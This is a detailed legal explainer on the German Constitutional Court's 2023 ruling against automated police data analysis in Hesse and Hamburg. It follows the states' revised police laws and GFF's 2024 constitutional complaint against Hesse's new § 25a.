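# Hesse and Hamburg after the 2023 Hessendata ruling: the amended police laws and GFF's new challenges

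## What did the Constitutional Court require of Hesse and Hamburg in 2023?

German police forces keep personal data in many separate databases, such as those for criminal records, everyday incident reports and phone records. Automated data analysis uses software to join these databases and search them for links between people, places, objects and events. Each of Germany's sixteen states has its own police act, so each state parliament decides whether its police may use such software and under what conditions. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down statutes that conflict with the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, ruled that Hesse and Hamburg had both given their police too much freedom to use automated data analysis.

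The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights, GFF) organised the cases. GFF is a Berlin non-profit that has gone to court over fundamental rights since 2015, funded by members and donors, not the government. The complainants were individuals, because people use a constitutional complaint to allege a breach of their own fundamental rights. GFF finds suitable plaintiffs, connects them with lawyers and pays for the case, according to FIfF's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Polizeigesetz und Verfassungsschutzgesetz Hessen eingelegt* (2019), a press release from an association of computing professionals that joined GFF in the Hessian case.

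Hesse bought the program Gotham from the US software company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the official English version of the judgment, the platform drew automatically on three police databases. One of them, ComVor, holds incident data, meaning records of everything reported to or handled by the police. Officers also used traffic data (who communicated with whom, when and where), the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. The Hessian interior ministry told the judges that 2,099 people had access and used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. In one case, according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), police arrested a suspected cash-machine bomber after hessenDATA placed the same car near several crime scenes.

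The platform had no statute of its own until the state parliament added § 25a to the police act (HSOG), in force from 4 July 2018. This old version let police analyse stored personal data "in justified individual cases", either to avert a danger to, for example, life, liberty or the security of the state, or as a precaution to prevent offences on the phone-tapping list in § 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The second purpose, crime prevention, accounted for about 12,000 of the 14,000 yearly cases and was decisive for the judgment.

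Hamburg adopted the Hessian text with small changes in § 49 of its act on police data processing (PolDVG), in force from 24 December 2019. Its parliament limited the power to data in "police filing systems" and replaced the word *Datenanalyse* with *Datenauswertung* (data interpretation) to signal that it did not want self-learning software. The police never used the power. According to the full German text of the judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), Hamburg had not tried to build a platform like hessenDATA.

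The Hessian complaint (1 BvR 1547/19) dates from 2 July 2019. The complainants included the lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız and Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence service has watched since her youth. The Hamburg complaint (1 BvR 2634/20) reached the court on 20 November 2020. Its complainants included a lawyer and two journalists, according to Humanistische Union's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Trojaner-Einsatz durch Verfassungsschutz und Predicitive-Policing-Befugnisse der Polizei in Hamburg*. Both complaints also challenged other powers, including the use of state spyware. The complainants withdrew some of these challenges, and the court separated the rest in November 2022. When it heard the two cases together on 20 December, only the two provisions on data analysis remained.

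### Why analysing old data is a new interference

The court found that automated data analysis interferes in two separate ways with informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide about the disclosure and use of one's personal data. This applies to everyone whose data the software uses, suspect or not. Hamburg's government had argued that an automated search was no different from an officer's deliberate look into a file. Hesse's had similarly argued that the police already held the data lawfully and the software only brought them together faster. The judges agreed in part, accepting that police have always combined information from different sources and that helping them do it better is a legitimate aim.

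The reuse of stored data is one interference, and it is governed by purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may serve another only under set conditions. An authority may reuse its own data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests (the things a law protects, such as life or property), even if it is only looking for a lead. It may use the data for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow police to collect them afresh for that purpose by comparably intrusive means, and if the data offer a concrete starting point for an investigation. Data from bugged homes and from covert remote searches of computers fall under a stricter rule, and every further use of them requires at least an identifiable danger (explained below). In its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), the Federal Constitutional Court added that police must in principle delete data once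 they have closed the case for which they collected them.

The other interference comes from the new knowledge that analysis produces. Purpose limitation dates from a time when people read and linked the records themselves, so their working hours limited what police could learn about anyone. The software is designed to overcome that limit. It can fill gaps in what police know about a person with data and algorithmic assumptions about the people and places around them, and can produce something close to a full profile. Respecting each record's original purpose may then protect the person too little, so the state needs a further justification.

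### From severity to conditions

How strong that justification must be depends on the severity of interference, meaning how much a measure restricts the right. The court tied severity mainly to the kind and amount of data and the method of analysis, both of which a parliament can control.

An analysis interferes less with people's rights if it excludes biometric data, material from social networks or intelligence services, and uninvolved persons (people in police records who are neither suspects nor contacts of suspects). The interference is also smaller if officers must add files by hand each time and if few officers have access. The judges also counted in the software's favour that it passes over most people in seconds and without consequences for them.

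The method of analysis affects how serious the intrusion is. A simple cross-check, in which an officer enters a name and the system returns matches, is relatively mild. The intrusion becomes more serious as the search relies less on known facts. Software may start without any search term from a case, look for statistical anomalies and link them with other databases, producing suspicions that nobody had grounds to look for. Machine assessments of how dangerous a particular person is, a form of "predictive policing", are especially serious.

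The conditions for using the software rise with severity:

| Severity of interference | What the statute must demand |
|---|---|
| Severe | An identifiable danger and, in addition, an especially weighty legal interest |
| Less severe | Either an identifiable danger, with a legal interest of at least considerable weight, or an especially weighty legal interest, with a threshold below identifiable danger |
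| Least severe: police gain no deeper insight into people's lives than slow manual work would realistically give them, or the software only finds dangerous places and produces no personal information | Purpose limitation alone may be enough |

Especially weighty interests are life, limb and liberty, the existence or security of the Federation or a state, and, on a narrow reading, infrastructure that society cannot do without. A specific danger (*konkrete Gefahr*) is a situation likely to cause harm soon if nobody acts. An identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) is an earlier stage, at which facts already point to a foreseeable kind of event and to particular people. General police experience is not enough to meet this test. Even in the bottom row of the table, police need some grounds to run personal data through an analysis.

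### Why both provisions failed

Neither parliament had put any real limit on data or methods, so both powers belonged in the top row, yet neither statute required an identifiable danger. According to GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*, the Hessian authorities insisted at the hearing that they used no artificial intelligence. But the court measured severity by what the wording allowed, regardless of what the police did in practice or what the technology could do at the time. Hamburg's change of vocabulary failed for the same reason, because the word *Datenauswertung* did not rule out data mining. This is also why Hamburg could lose the case even though its power had never been used on anyone's data.

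The hearing showed that Hesse's ComVor system contains data on witnesses, people who file complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. When the judges asked how officers made sure that an entry offered a concrete lead, the ministry answered that one could never rule out its relevance, and that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense. A single radio cell query, which asks network operators for the phones active around a mast, yields around 100,000 pieces of data, and two years of such queries were accessible. The ministry said it kept telecommunications traffic data out of crime-prevention analyses, but no clear rule in the statute guaranteed this. Police also did not label data by origin, so the court could not see how they would reliably filter out data from intrusive surveillance.

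The only limit on all this was the phrase "justified individual case". Hessian police read it fairly strictly. They required facts suggesting that someone had already committed a listed offence and, on that basis, a reason to expect similar ones. For some fields of crime, though, they assumed that more would follow. The court thought this practice could serve as a starting point for a much narrower law, but the statute did not contain it, and the practice was not aimed at an identifiable danger. The list of offences was also defective because it includes preparatory acts, which are punishable before anyone is in danger.

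### What parliament must decide itself

A parliament that wants police to analyse data before any identifiable danger exists must therefore narrow the power, and the court set out which limits belong in the statute:

- It must settle which datasets may enter the platform and how far this may happen automatically. If its list is not exhaustive, it must provide for published criteria in delegated legislation.
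- It must exclude data from bugged homes and remote searches, restrict data from other serious surveillance, and ensure that police label or separate such data before the analysis starts.
- Unless the data are very limited from the outset, it must confine access to qualified officers.
- It must expressly rule out self-learning systems and set basic limits on automation. A modest configuration of the software by the police is no substitute.

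Parliament may leave technical and organisational details to the executive, either by authorising an ordinance or by leaving them to an administrative regulation, a set of rules that the executive issues for its own staff without a vote in parliament. In return, the statute must require the authorities to set out the criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. The court reasoned that vague police powers normally become clearer as people sue over them, but people whose data are analysed rarely find out and so rarely sue. Publishing the criteria at least lets data protection officers check whether the police follow them. How much Hesse could delegate on these terms became a central dispute over its next law.

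The judges did not decide whether parliament must also limit the data and methods if it requires an identifiable danger to an especially weighty interest.

Above that threshold, the court would allow police to use self-learning systems, but only with special procedural safeguards, because a system that refines its own search profiles can become too opaque for anyone to check. It also warned that software from private actors or foreign states might let third parties manipulate or access data unnoticed. The passage names no company, but it is clearly relevant to a platform built by Palantir.

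Error and discrimination also count towards severity. If software looks for statistical patterns in large datasets, the state must secure the quality of the data and prevent a distorted or discriminatory selection. If the matching is complex, the state may also have to monitor the program's performance over time. The court considered it essential for oversight that there be written reasons in each case why officers used particular datasets to prevent particular offences. Data protection officers inside and outside the police may divide the checks and work by random sample.

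### Void in Hamburg, provisional in Hesse

The court declared the crime-prevention part of Hamburg's § 49 void at once. This is the normal result for an unconstitutional provision, and there was no sign that Hamburg's police meant to use the power in the short or medium term. The court declared the corresponding part of Hesse's § 25a only incompatible with the Basic Law and let it remain in force until parliament replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. It did so because the power was important for Hessian police work and because the police, though they used it regularly, had not exploited its more far-reaching possibilities.

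The Court attached conditions to the reprieve. Specific facts had to support the suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious offence from the narrower list in § 100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The circumstances of the case also had to suggest that similar offences would follow and endanger life, limb or the existence or security of the Federation or a state. Each time, officers had to explain in writing why these conditions were met and why the data they used were suitable. They had to exclude all information from bugged homes, remote searches, phone tapping, traffic data queries, long-term observation, undercover investigators, informants and comparably serious measures.

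These terms are a tightened version of Hesse's own practice. They do not mention an identifiable danger, and the court said they did not predetermine the new law, so they are a poor guide to what a permanent provision must contain.

### What the complainants did not win

The court admitted only the challenge to the threshold for crime prevention and rejected the rest as inadmissible. It therefore did not decide whether the two laws protected sufficiently weighty interests, respected purpose limitation, gave people enough transparency and legal protection, or contained adequate safeguards for artificial intelligence. The complainants had mostly said too little about what the constitution required on these points. They also had not explained why other provisions of state police and data protection law did not already supply the safeguards they said were missing. Each state had to pay two thirds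 of the complainants' costs.

The ruling left in place both states' power to analyse data in order to avert a danger. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* describes the Hamburg law as null and void, which goes further than the court's order. An expert opinion for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, stresses that the judges set few fixed limits and left much undecided, and concludes that legislators kept wide discretion in designing such powers.

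## How did the two states change their police laws after the ruling?

Hesse had to replace its provision by the end of September 2023, while Hamburg had no deadline and no platform in operation. Both states were free to pass new provisions. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, the police-law commentator Bäuerle (2026) counts almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of German security authorities in which the court likewise required changes to the law instead of banning the power itself. He adds that both states revised their rules.

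### Nine days in the Hessian parliament

Hesse's governing parties, the Christian Democrats (CDU) and the Greens, added a new § 25a to a bill that the state parliament had been working on since 2022, which changed several security laws and reorganised the riot police. They introduced the amendment (Landtag paper 20/11235) on 20 June 2023, according to HBDI's *Zweiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Sechster Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2023), the annual report of Hesse's data protection commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel. The law is dated 29 June and took effect on 12 July, eleven weeks before the deadline.

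Parliament had held public hearings on the original bill and on a set of amendments from March 2023, and Roßnagel gave evidence on both. It held no hearing on the June amendment, so he could not comment on the new § 25a, a long and technical provision that he would have to supervise. He had earlier told the Constitutional Court, as an expert, that the old version raised serious constitutional doubts. In his report he gives no verdict on the new text and promises to follow its use "attentively and critically".

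The coalition wanted to keep hessenDATA in use. Singelnstein (2024) cites the amendment's explanatory notes for this in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, the complaint he wrote for GFF's plaintiffs against the new law.

### Merging first, analysis second

The old version only listed some things the software might do, such as finding connections between people and objects or discarding unimportant information. The 2023 version describes a two-step procedure.

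In the first step, police automatically merge lawfully stored personal data on an analysis platform. The law requires no danger or suspicion for this step. In the second step, an officer starts an analysis, and the software links, prepares and evaluates the merged data, if necessary together with other lawfully collected police data. The legal conditions apply to this second step.

BlnBDI's *Stellungnahme der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum Änderungsantrag* (2025), an opinion by Berlin's data protection commissioner on a similar bill there, reads the law differently and cites Hesse as a state that also sets a threshold for merging data. The commissioner may be thinking of a later sentence in the Hessian law, which lists the data that police may merge "for the purpose of" an analysis. But the law also provides for traffic data to stay on the platform for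 two years as a rule, which makes little sense unless the platform holds a standing stock of data before police have a case to analyse.

To run an analysis, an officer must trigger the search by hand, using targeted criteria that relate to a particular occasion. The search must follow rules, in a sequence of steps defined by people. In a case like the cash-machine bombings, an officer could enter a number plate from the file and have the software look for it in other records. The platform may not be connected directly to internet services.

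Hesse added these limits in response to the court's demand that parliament expressly rule out self-learning systems. But the 2023 version doesn't mention self-learning systems or artificial intelligence, and relies instead on the phrase about rule-based steps. Berlin's first draft used nearly the same phrase, and BlnBDI reports that the drafters said it excluded self-learning AI. GFF disputes that Hesse's wording excludes such systems.

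| | Old version (2018) | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Specific danger | Sufficient, if it threatens listed interests | The same |
| Identifiable danger | No separate ground | Sufficient, if it concerns offences of considerable significance |
| Crime prevention | "Justified individual cases", offences in § 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure | Facts suggesting planned serious or especially serious offences |
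| Data sources | Any stored personal data | Seven listed sources, plus additions from registers and the internet |
| Excluded data | None | Home surveillance and remote computer searches; incident data on uninvolved persons; traffic data in crime prevention |
| Method | No limits | Manual start, targeted criteria, rule-based steps |
| Checks on use | None in § 25a beyond consulting the state commissioner on set-up and major changes | Also logging, reasons for each analysis, spot checks |

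### When may an officer start an analysis?

The first of the three grounds is a specific danger to the existence or security of the Federation or a state, to a person's life, limb or liberty, or to property of significant value that the public has an interest in preserving. A danger of comparable damage to the environment also counts. Parliament kept this list from the old version, whose danger clause the court had left in force. The danger need not come from a crime.

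The new ground of identifiable danger requires facts that justify the assumption that offences of considerable significance will occur within a foreseeable period and in a way that is already specific at least in kind. § 13(3) of the police act defines these offences in what Singelnstein describes as a broad catalogue. The wording of the new ground follows the court's formula for the event, but omits the court's requirement that the facts also point to particular people.

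The amended law again allows analysis to prevent crime, the ground the court had found unconstitutional, but in a different form. Police now need facts that justify assuming that someone intends to commit serious or especially serious offences, and the analysis must be necessary to prevent them. The law does not require a specific kind of event or a foreseeable period in which it would occur, so police can use this ground before there is an identifiable danger.

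Parliament also dropped the reference to the phone-tapping list in § 100a(2), which the court had criticised for including preparatory acts, without replacing it with another list. The Code of Criminal Procedure calls the offences in § 100a "serious" and those in § 100b "especially serious", so an officer might reasonably turn to those lists, but § 25a cites neither.

Hesse's permanent 2023 rule is looser in three ways than the court's interim conditions, under which Hessian police had worked since February. It requires no earlier offence, lists telecommunications data among the permitted sources, and contains no general ban on material from informants or observation. The interim conditions did not bind parliament, so these differences alone do not make the new rule unconstitutional.

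Analysis for crime prevention starts before there is an identifiable danger, so under the court's ruling it can be lawful only if limits on data and method make the interference less severe. The drafters evidently recognised this, as they described the law's scheme as a "functional reduction of the intensity of interference", to be achieved by analysing less data, choosing appropriate methods and protecting uninvolved people as far as possible.

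### Which data go in and which stay out?

The law names seven sources for the platform:

- incident data
- data from criminal cases
- the police's own information systems
- traffic data
- telecommunications data
- data from seized items, such as phones
- messages that police forces exchange with each other

Most of this data was already in hessenDATA or accessible through it before the ruling. The list therefore makes public what the platform may contain, which the old version did not, but it does little to reduce that content.

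Officers may add the results of targeted queries in state registers kept separately from the platform, as well as individual records from internet sources that police have stored separately. An officer can therefore save a social media post and include it in an analysis, but the software may not search the network itself.

The amended law restricts analysis mainly by excluding certain data. As the court had required, police may not include data from bugged homes or covert remote searches of computers in any analysis. They also may not include traffic data in an analysis for crime prevention. The interior ministry had told the judges that its police already worked this way, and parliament has now made it a rule. Police may still use traffic data when there is a specific or identifiable danger.

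The third exclusion protects uninvolved people, but only in incident data. It should keep out a witness to a burglary or someone who reported a noisy neighbour. It does not cover someone whose phone happened to be near a mast when police ran a radio cell query, because that record is traffic data. Police cannot include the record in analyses for crime prevention, but they can in the other two cases.

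The exclusion's effect also depends on who counts as uninvolved. The law distinguishes uninvolved persons from convicted, accused and suspected persons, "other persons who gave occasion" for police action, and the contacts of all these people. At the hearing, the ministry took the view that nobody in the incident system is uninvolved. If officers followed that view, the exclusion would remove almost nothing. The law leaves the details to an administrative regulation.

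### The two schemes in the administrative regulation

The new § 25a relies heavily on that regulation. It has to ensure that police respect purpose limitation, and the authorities must publish it. Parliament prescribed two schemes for the regulation and set out principles for each.

The scheme for access rights determines which officers can see which data. It divides access by area of crime (*Phänomenbereich*) and takes account of the legal interests at stake and the urgency of police action. Its guiding principle is that the more data a level of access covers, the fewer officers may have it. The regulation must describe the areas of crime, weigh them against each other, and set the rank, function and qualifications that an officer needs for each level of access. Parliament itself did not name the areas or set a maximum number of users.

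The scheme for categorising and labelling decides which data may enter which analysis. It sorts records in two ways:

- **By the person's connection to the crime.** The stronger the connection between a person and the area of crime, the more complex the analysis may be. For people with a weak connection, the analysis must stay simple.
- **By how police obtained the data.** If collecting the data cut deeply into someone's rights, the regulation must restrict their later use, and technical safeguards must make the restriction work in practice.

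The rule on how police obtained the data responds to the judges' criticism that Hessian police did not label data by origin. The statute now requires a solution to this problem, but whether there is one depends on the regulation and the software. Singelnstein notes that parliament made especially heavy use of the option to regulate through administrative rules, and GFF's main objection to the law builds on this point.

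### Logs, reasons and spot checks

The 2023 version also controls what officers do on the platform. The system logs every access. Officers must give reasons for each analysis, both to check their own thinking and to let others review it later. The regulation determines what those reasons must contain. The police's internal data protection officer may carry out spot checks, but the law does not require them or set an interval.

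The amendment that Berlin's governing parties proposed in 2025 went further on this point. It called for a check at least every two years and a duty to notify people against whom police take further measures after an analysis. BlnBDI still found this too weak and recommended yearly checks, or half-yearly ones for self-learning systems. Hesse's § 25a contains no duty to notify.

The police must still consult Hesse's data protection commissioner before they set up the software or change it substantially, or afterwards if the matter is urgent. Parliament amended the police act again with the *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Inneren Sicherheit in Hessen* (Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Hessen, 2024), which among other things regulates police drones.

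### Hamburg's unused power

Hamburg's § 49 was part of a much larger reform. The act on police data processing of 12 December 2019 replaced a 1991 law and implemented the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, according to Golla and Korenke's *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* (2026). Hamburg's government, the Senate, was then made up of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens. It put the bill to parliament on 30 July 2019 and wanted it passed before the election in February 2020, according to Humanistische Union's *Die HU protestiert gegen geplante Hamburger Polizeigesetze* (2019). At a committee meeting that autumn, the SPD chairman cut off the state's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, for no apparent reason, according to Kirsche's *Rot-grüner Grundrechtseingriff* (2019).

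Section 49 closely followed the old Hessian rule. In *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, GFF objected that police could build profiles from an unspecified amount of data, possibly including social media. It also found no clear rule on whom police could profile or how long they could keep the results. The restriction to "police filing systems" only partly addresses these objections, since police can file a social media post like any other document.

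None of it happened, because Hamburg had no software platform on which to exercise the power.

After the ruling (operative part in Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2023), Hamburg's § 49 still allowed data analysis to avert dangers. It did not list which data the police could use, and it set no limits on methods beyond those in its 2019 wording. Hamburg could legally have bought an analysis platform the next day and used it against specific dangers.

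Bäuerle counts Hamburg with Hesse among the states that revised their provisions in response to the judgment. Hamburg's reform appears to date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), the annual report of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, has a chapter on changes to the PolDVG, which were part of a wider revision of police and domestic intelligence law.

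Berlin's drafters then used Hamburg's and Hesse's provisions as models for their own bill. According to Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI), Hamburg's law sets a threshold for merging data as well as for analysing it. This would be a substantial limit, because police would need a sufficient reason before merging data and could not keep everyone's records combined for future cases. However, the evidence that Hamburg's law sets this threshold is weak. The commissioner says the same of Hesse's law, whose wording hardly supports her, and she compares the provisions only in passing.

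Section 4 of Hamburg's act also applies to any analysis. It allows police to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or political opinions, only where this is strictly necessary for their tasks, and requires safeguards such as restricted staff access or separate processing. Golla and Korenke doubt that such a general rule can justify intrusive measures by itself. Golla is not neutral, since he wrote the complaint against § 49.

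The two authors also point out that Hamburg's police must notify people after covert measures such as phone tapping or the use of undercover investigators, but have no duty to tell them what happens to the data afterwards. Someone may therefore receive a letter about a tapped phone and never learn that the police later ran the recordings through another system.

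## Why does GFF say Hesse's new law still falls short, and how strong are its arguments?

GFF went back to the Constitutional Court on 21 June 2024, just under three weeks before the one-year deadline for challenging the 2023 version. Singelnstein, a law professor in Frankfurt, wrote the complaint for six people. GFF's case summary, *Hesse pushes the boundaries of big data analysis*, describes them as activists, journalists and lawyers. Two of them, Başay-Yıldız and Franz Josef Hanke of the Humanistische Union, had already won in 2023. Because people rarely find out whether police have analysed their data, the six only have to show that it is reasonably likely. For a defence lawyer, having their number stored in a client's phone may be enough.

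In the complaint, Singelnstein argues that Hesse's limits on data and methods are too weak to make the interference less severe. If so, the court's standard would require police to have an identifiable danger to an especially weighty legal interest. He argues that two of the law's three grounds do not require this. He relies throughout on Bäuerle's legal commentary on § 25a, in which Bäuerle calls the amendments a "wordy sham restriction", so the two largely represent one line of criticism.

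GFF accepts the threshold of the first ground, agreeing that a specific danger to life, liberty or the other listed interests justifies even a severe interference. If GFF won only on thresholds, Hessian police could keep using hessenDATA against such dangers.

### Almost everything the police hold can still go in

The court had told parliaments that they could make the intrusion less severe by limiting the origin, amount and type of data. Hesse's list of seven sources is exhaustive, but GFF objects that it names databases and hardly restricts what is in them. "Police information systems" could include INPOL, the system that federal and state police share. Data from other states, foreign authorities or intelligence services could also be included once Hessian police have stored them. The bill's explanatory notes list only two police information systems, POLAS-HE and EPOST 810, but the statute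 has no such limit. Seized phones add photos, videos and screenshots of chats, and nothing in § 25a excludes biometric data.

The ban on data from bugged homes and remote computer searches changes little, because Hessian authorities have collected practically none in recent years. The law still allows data from phone taps, which they do use. According to the notes, however, the contents of calls and messages sit in a free-text field. An officer can open it with an extra click, but the software does not process the text unless police have first assessed and prepared it. That would be a real safeguard, but the statute does not require it. In 2023 the judges refused to take into account restraint that Hesse's law did not require, so GFF is applying the judgment on this point.

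GFF's objection to the access rules is weaker. The court expected that fewer users would mean fewer analyses. The administrative regulation gives full access to only a few officers, but places them in units that run searches for other departments. Bäuerle concludes that this centralises the analyses without reducing their number. But the court also wanted parliament to limit access to qualified officers, and specialist units are an obvious way to do that.

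Purpose limitation is a more serious problem. Police may tap phones only for offences on a statutory list. The drafters assumed that data from these taps could lawfully enter an analysis under any of the three grounds. But the second ground covers offences of "considerable significance", which can include simple assault or drug possession, and neither is on the phone-tapping list. Police could analyse a recording to prevent an offence for which they could never have ordered the tap. The 2023 version refers to the general rules on purpose limitation, as Singelnstein acknowledges, but officers can follow those rules only if they can see where each record came from.

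Hesse's police act imposes a general duty to label data (§ 20a). Bäuerle thinks this duty applies to the platform, while Singelnstein doubts it because § 25a does not mention it. The duty also lapses where labelling is technically impossible or takes disproportionate effort, which rewards police for not building the necessary tools. GFF wants unlabelled data excluded by default. This follows from the judgment for data from serious surveillance, which police must label or separate before an analysis, but GFF's demand goes beyond the judgment by covering all other records too.

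Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why German parliaments have generally made little use of their power to choose the datasets. In Hesse, the likely reason is that much of hessenDATA's usefulness comes from joining many kinds of data.

### A witness in two databases

GFF acknowledges that excluding uninvolved persons is an improvement at first sight. The notes define them as people who came into contact with a police matter only by chance. This departs from the ministry's position at the 2022 hearing that the incident system contains no uninvolved people. But someone who reports a crime does not contact the police by chance, and the law does not define who counts as a suspect's "contact". The drafters wrote that the process only "tends" to filter out uninvolved people before the next steps. GFF warns that even a person who asks the police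 what they have stored about her may end up in a later analysis.

Suppose a woman sees a burglary and gives the police her name and phone number, which they enter in the incident system. Detectives then run a radio cell query for the area, and her phone is among the results. Months later, an officer starts an analysis in another matter. The statute treats her data as follows:

| Her data | Specific danger | Identifiable danger | Crime prevention |
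|---|---|---|---|
| Incident record, if police class her as uninvolved | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Traffic data from the radio cell query | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Her details in a case file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

As long as the burglary is only an incident, the first two rows apply, so under the first two grounds the software could show that her phone was near the burgled house without showing the record that explains why. An officer could look that record up separately, but would first need a reason to.

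Her position gets worse when detectives open a case and enter her details in the case management system, which is designed to show connections between people, places and objects. The exclusion covers only incident data, so police can now include her name and number in an analysis on any of the three grounds. On the first two, the software can also match her number with the traffic data. Officers can also change her classification in the incident system at any time.

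Purpose limitation still gives witnesses some protection, and the regulation must keep the analysis simple for people with only a weak connection to the crime. But witnesses may be worse off than former suspects, because police may reuse a suspect's data from a criminal case only if facts suggest that they will have to investigate that person again, and no such test applies to witnesses. Bäuerle proposes reading the rule so that it also protects uninvolved people. Singelnstein replies that parliament must write such a limit into the law, because people who never learn of an analysis cannot ask a court to interpret the rule in their favour.

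The judgment treats excluding uninvolved people from an analysis as one way to reduce the severity of the interference, not as an absolute right, so this gap mainly strengthens GFF's case for stricter thresholds. GFF also wants to ban the use of traffic data under the second ground. This goes beyond the judgment, which allows even severe interference where there is an identifiable danger to an especially weighty interest.

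### What does "rule-based" rule out?

Hesse's drafters tried to exclude self-learning systems, as the court had demanded, by describing a deterministic system. The court had defined a deterministic system as one whose analytical function is fixed in the software and cannot change by itself.

GFF objects that the statute's phrase about rule-based steps does not specify who makes the rules within each step. A developer could prescribe three steps (collect the records, rate their similarity, list the closest matches) but leave the similarity rating to a program that refines its own criteria. The program would then set the rule that decides whose name comes up. This objection closely follows the judgment, and Hesse could have answered it with one sentence banning self-learning systems.

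Singelnstein's second version of the argument is more ambitious. A company could train a model before delivery and then freeze it, and any bias in the training data would carry over into police work. But a frozen model cannot change by itself, so it arguably fits the court's own definition of a deterministic system. GFF is therefore asking the judges to extend their concern about self-learning systems to the way developers build software. Singelnstein also welcomes that the software is not allowed to keep learning from police data, which seems to conflict with his claim that the wording fails to prevent this. The judges might read the clause in light of the notes and accept the clause.

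AI aside, § 25a sets no limit on how many times the software may compare results with further datasets. It also lets police use the merged data "for statistical purposes". The Chaos Computer Club's opinion on the case, *zur automatisierten Datenanalyse im Hessischen Gesetz über die öffentliche Sicherheit und Ordnung* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), also discusses how open-ended the permitted methods are. Hesse can answer that an officer must start each search by hand, for a particular occasion and with targeted criteria, so the software cannot trawl the data by itself. GFF replies that the criteria can be very broad.

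The rule that an analysis may be more complex the closer a person's connection to the crime does little to limit analyses. One analysis can cover a suspect, his sister and hundreds of strangers at once, and the law does not specify whose connection counts. It also does not define "simple" or "complex". GFF's argument is strong on this point because the court had required the statute itself to set basic limits on automation.

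GFF also has a good case on error and discrimination. Section 25a permits statistical use without the safeguards for data quality and against discriminatory selection that the court requires in such cases. Hesse's general data protection law requires privacy-friendly design and requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments, but it does not specifically address discrimination. This matters most for groups that are overrepresented in police databases. GFF points out that people in these groups often already face discrimination.

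The EU's AI Act may fill part of the gap. *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer 2026) says such analysis tools usually already count as high-risk AI under the Act. When Singelnstein wrote the complaint, he expected the Act's safeguards for these systems to apply only from July 2027. It would also be awkward for Hesse to rely on them, because its authorities told the court in 2022 that they used no artificial intelligence.

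### Details or essential decisions?

GFF's main objection is that parliament did not make these choices itself. Under German constitutional law, parliament must itself decide whatever is essential to the exercise of fundamental rights, so that the public can follow the debate and the opposition can take part. The 2023 judgment lets parliament delegate details only where more detailed legislation would be impractical, and the dispute is about what counts as a detail.

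The regulation divides access to the data among only three areas of crime: serious crime, organised crime and crimes against the security of the state. Singelnstein argues that "serious crime" covers so many police departments that it hardly restricts anyone, and that the statute would permit even two largely overlapping areas. The executive's schemes must also "orient" themselves towards using less data and protecting uninvolved people, but he argues that this clause creates no obligation. Because the rules are in a regulation, the executive can change them without a public debate in parliament.

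Hesse has a better defence here than on most other points. The judges accepted that fast-changing technology may call for rules the executive can update. Legal scholars whom Singelnstein cites make the same point more generally, and one draws a comparison with environmental law, where the executive sets emission limits. The Hessian parliament also set some standards, guiding principles and minimum contents for the executive to follow. GFF itself considers an access scheme a good idea in principle.

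This defence is stronger on how finely to divide crime into areas, which the court has not settled. GFF itself asks the court to clarify the limits of delegation for the benefit of other states. The defence is weaker on data from serious surveillance. Parliament told the executive to respect the "restricted usability" of these data without listing the surveillance powers it meant. Such a list would not change with each software update, and the court had specifically told parliament to restrict these data itself. The court had also wanted parliament to specify how the authorities publish their criteria. Hesse requires publication but does not regulate its form, though this omission is small and would be easy to repair.

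### How early, and for which offences?

GFF objects that the second ground, identifiable danger, omits the court's requirement that the facts point to particular people. The court wants police to direct a measure at known individuals and largely confine it to them. This is one of GFF's strongest points, although the judges could fix the clause by reading the missing requirement into it.

GFF also fears that police could use the software over trivial matters. Offences of "considerable significance" cover all felonies (*Verbrechen*), which carry a minimum sentence of one year, and certain lesser offences, such as those against valuable property or those committed by gangs. GFF's fear goes a little far, because a lesser offence counts only if it is likely to disturb public peace particularly badly in the individual case. But a gang's thefts may meet this test without threatening anyone's life,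 limb or liberty, and a severe interference would require such a threat. If the court finds that Hesse has made the interference less severe, interests of considerable weight are enough. GFF's objection to the second ground then rests on the missing reference to particular people.

The third ground, crime prevention, is more vulnerable. According to the notes, an offence is "serious" if the maximum sentence is at least five years and "especially serious" if it is at least ten. Ordinary theft carries up to five years under the German Criminal Code, so it would count as serious. Also according to the notes, the phone-tapping and remote-search lists matter most in practice, but the statute refers to neither. Before an identifiable danger exists, the court allows analysis only to protect especially weighty interests, which ordinary theft does not threaten.

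Singelnstein concentrates on preparatory offences, such as preparing a serious act of violence against the state or founding a criminal organisation. These offences come before any danger, and police could use the third ground even earlier, before there is an identifiable danger that someone will commit one. GFF gives the example of climate activists, whom some want to prosecute as a criminal organisation. It says a purchase at a hardware store might be enough to prompt an analysis.

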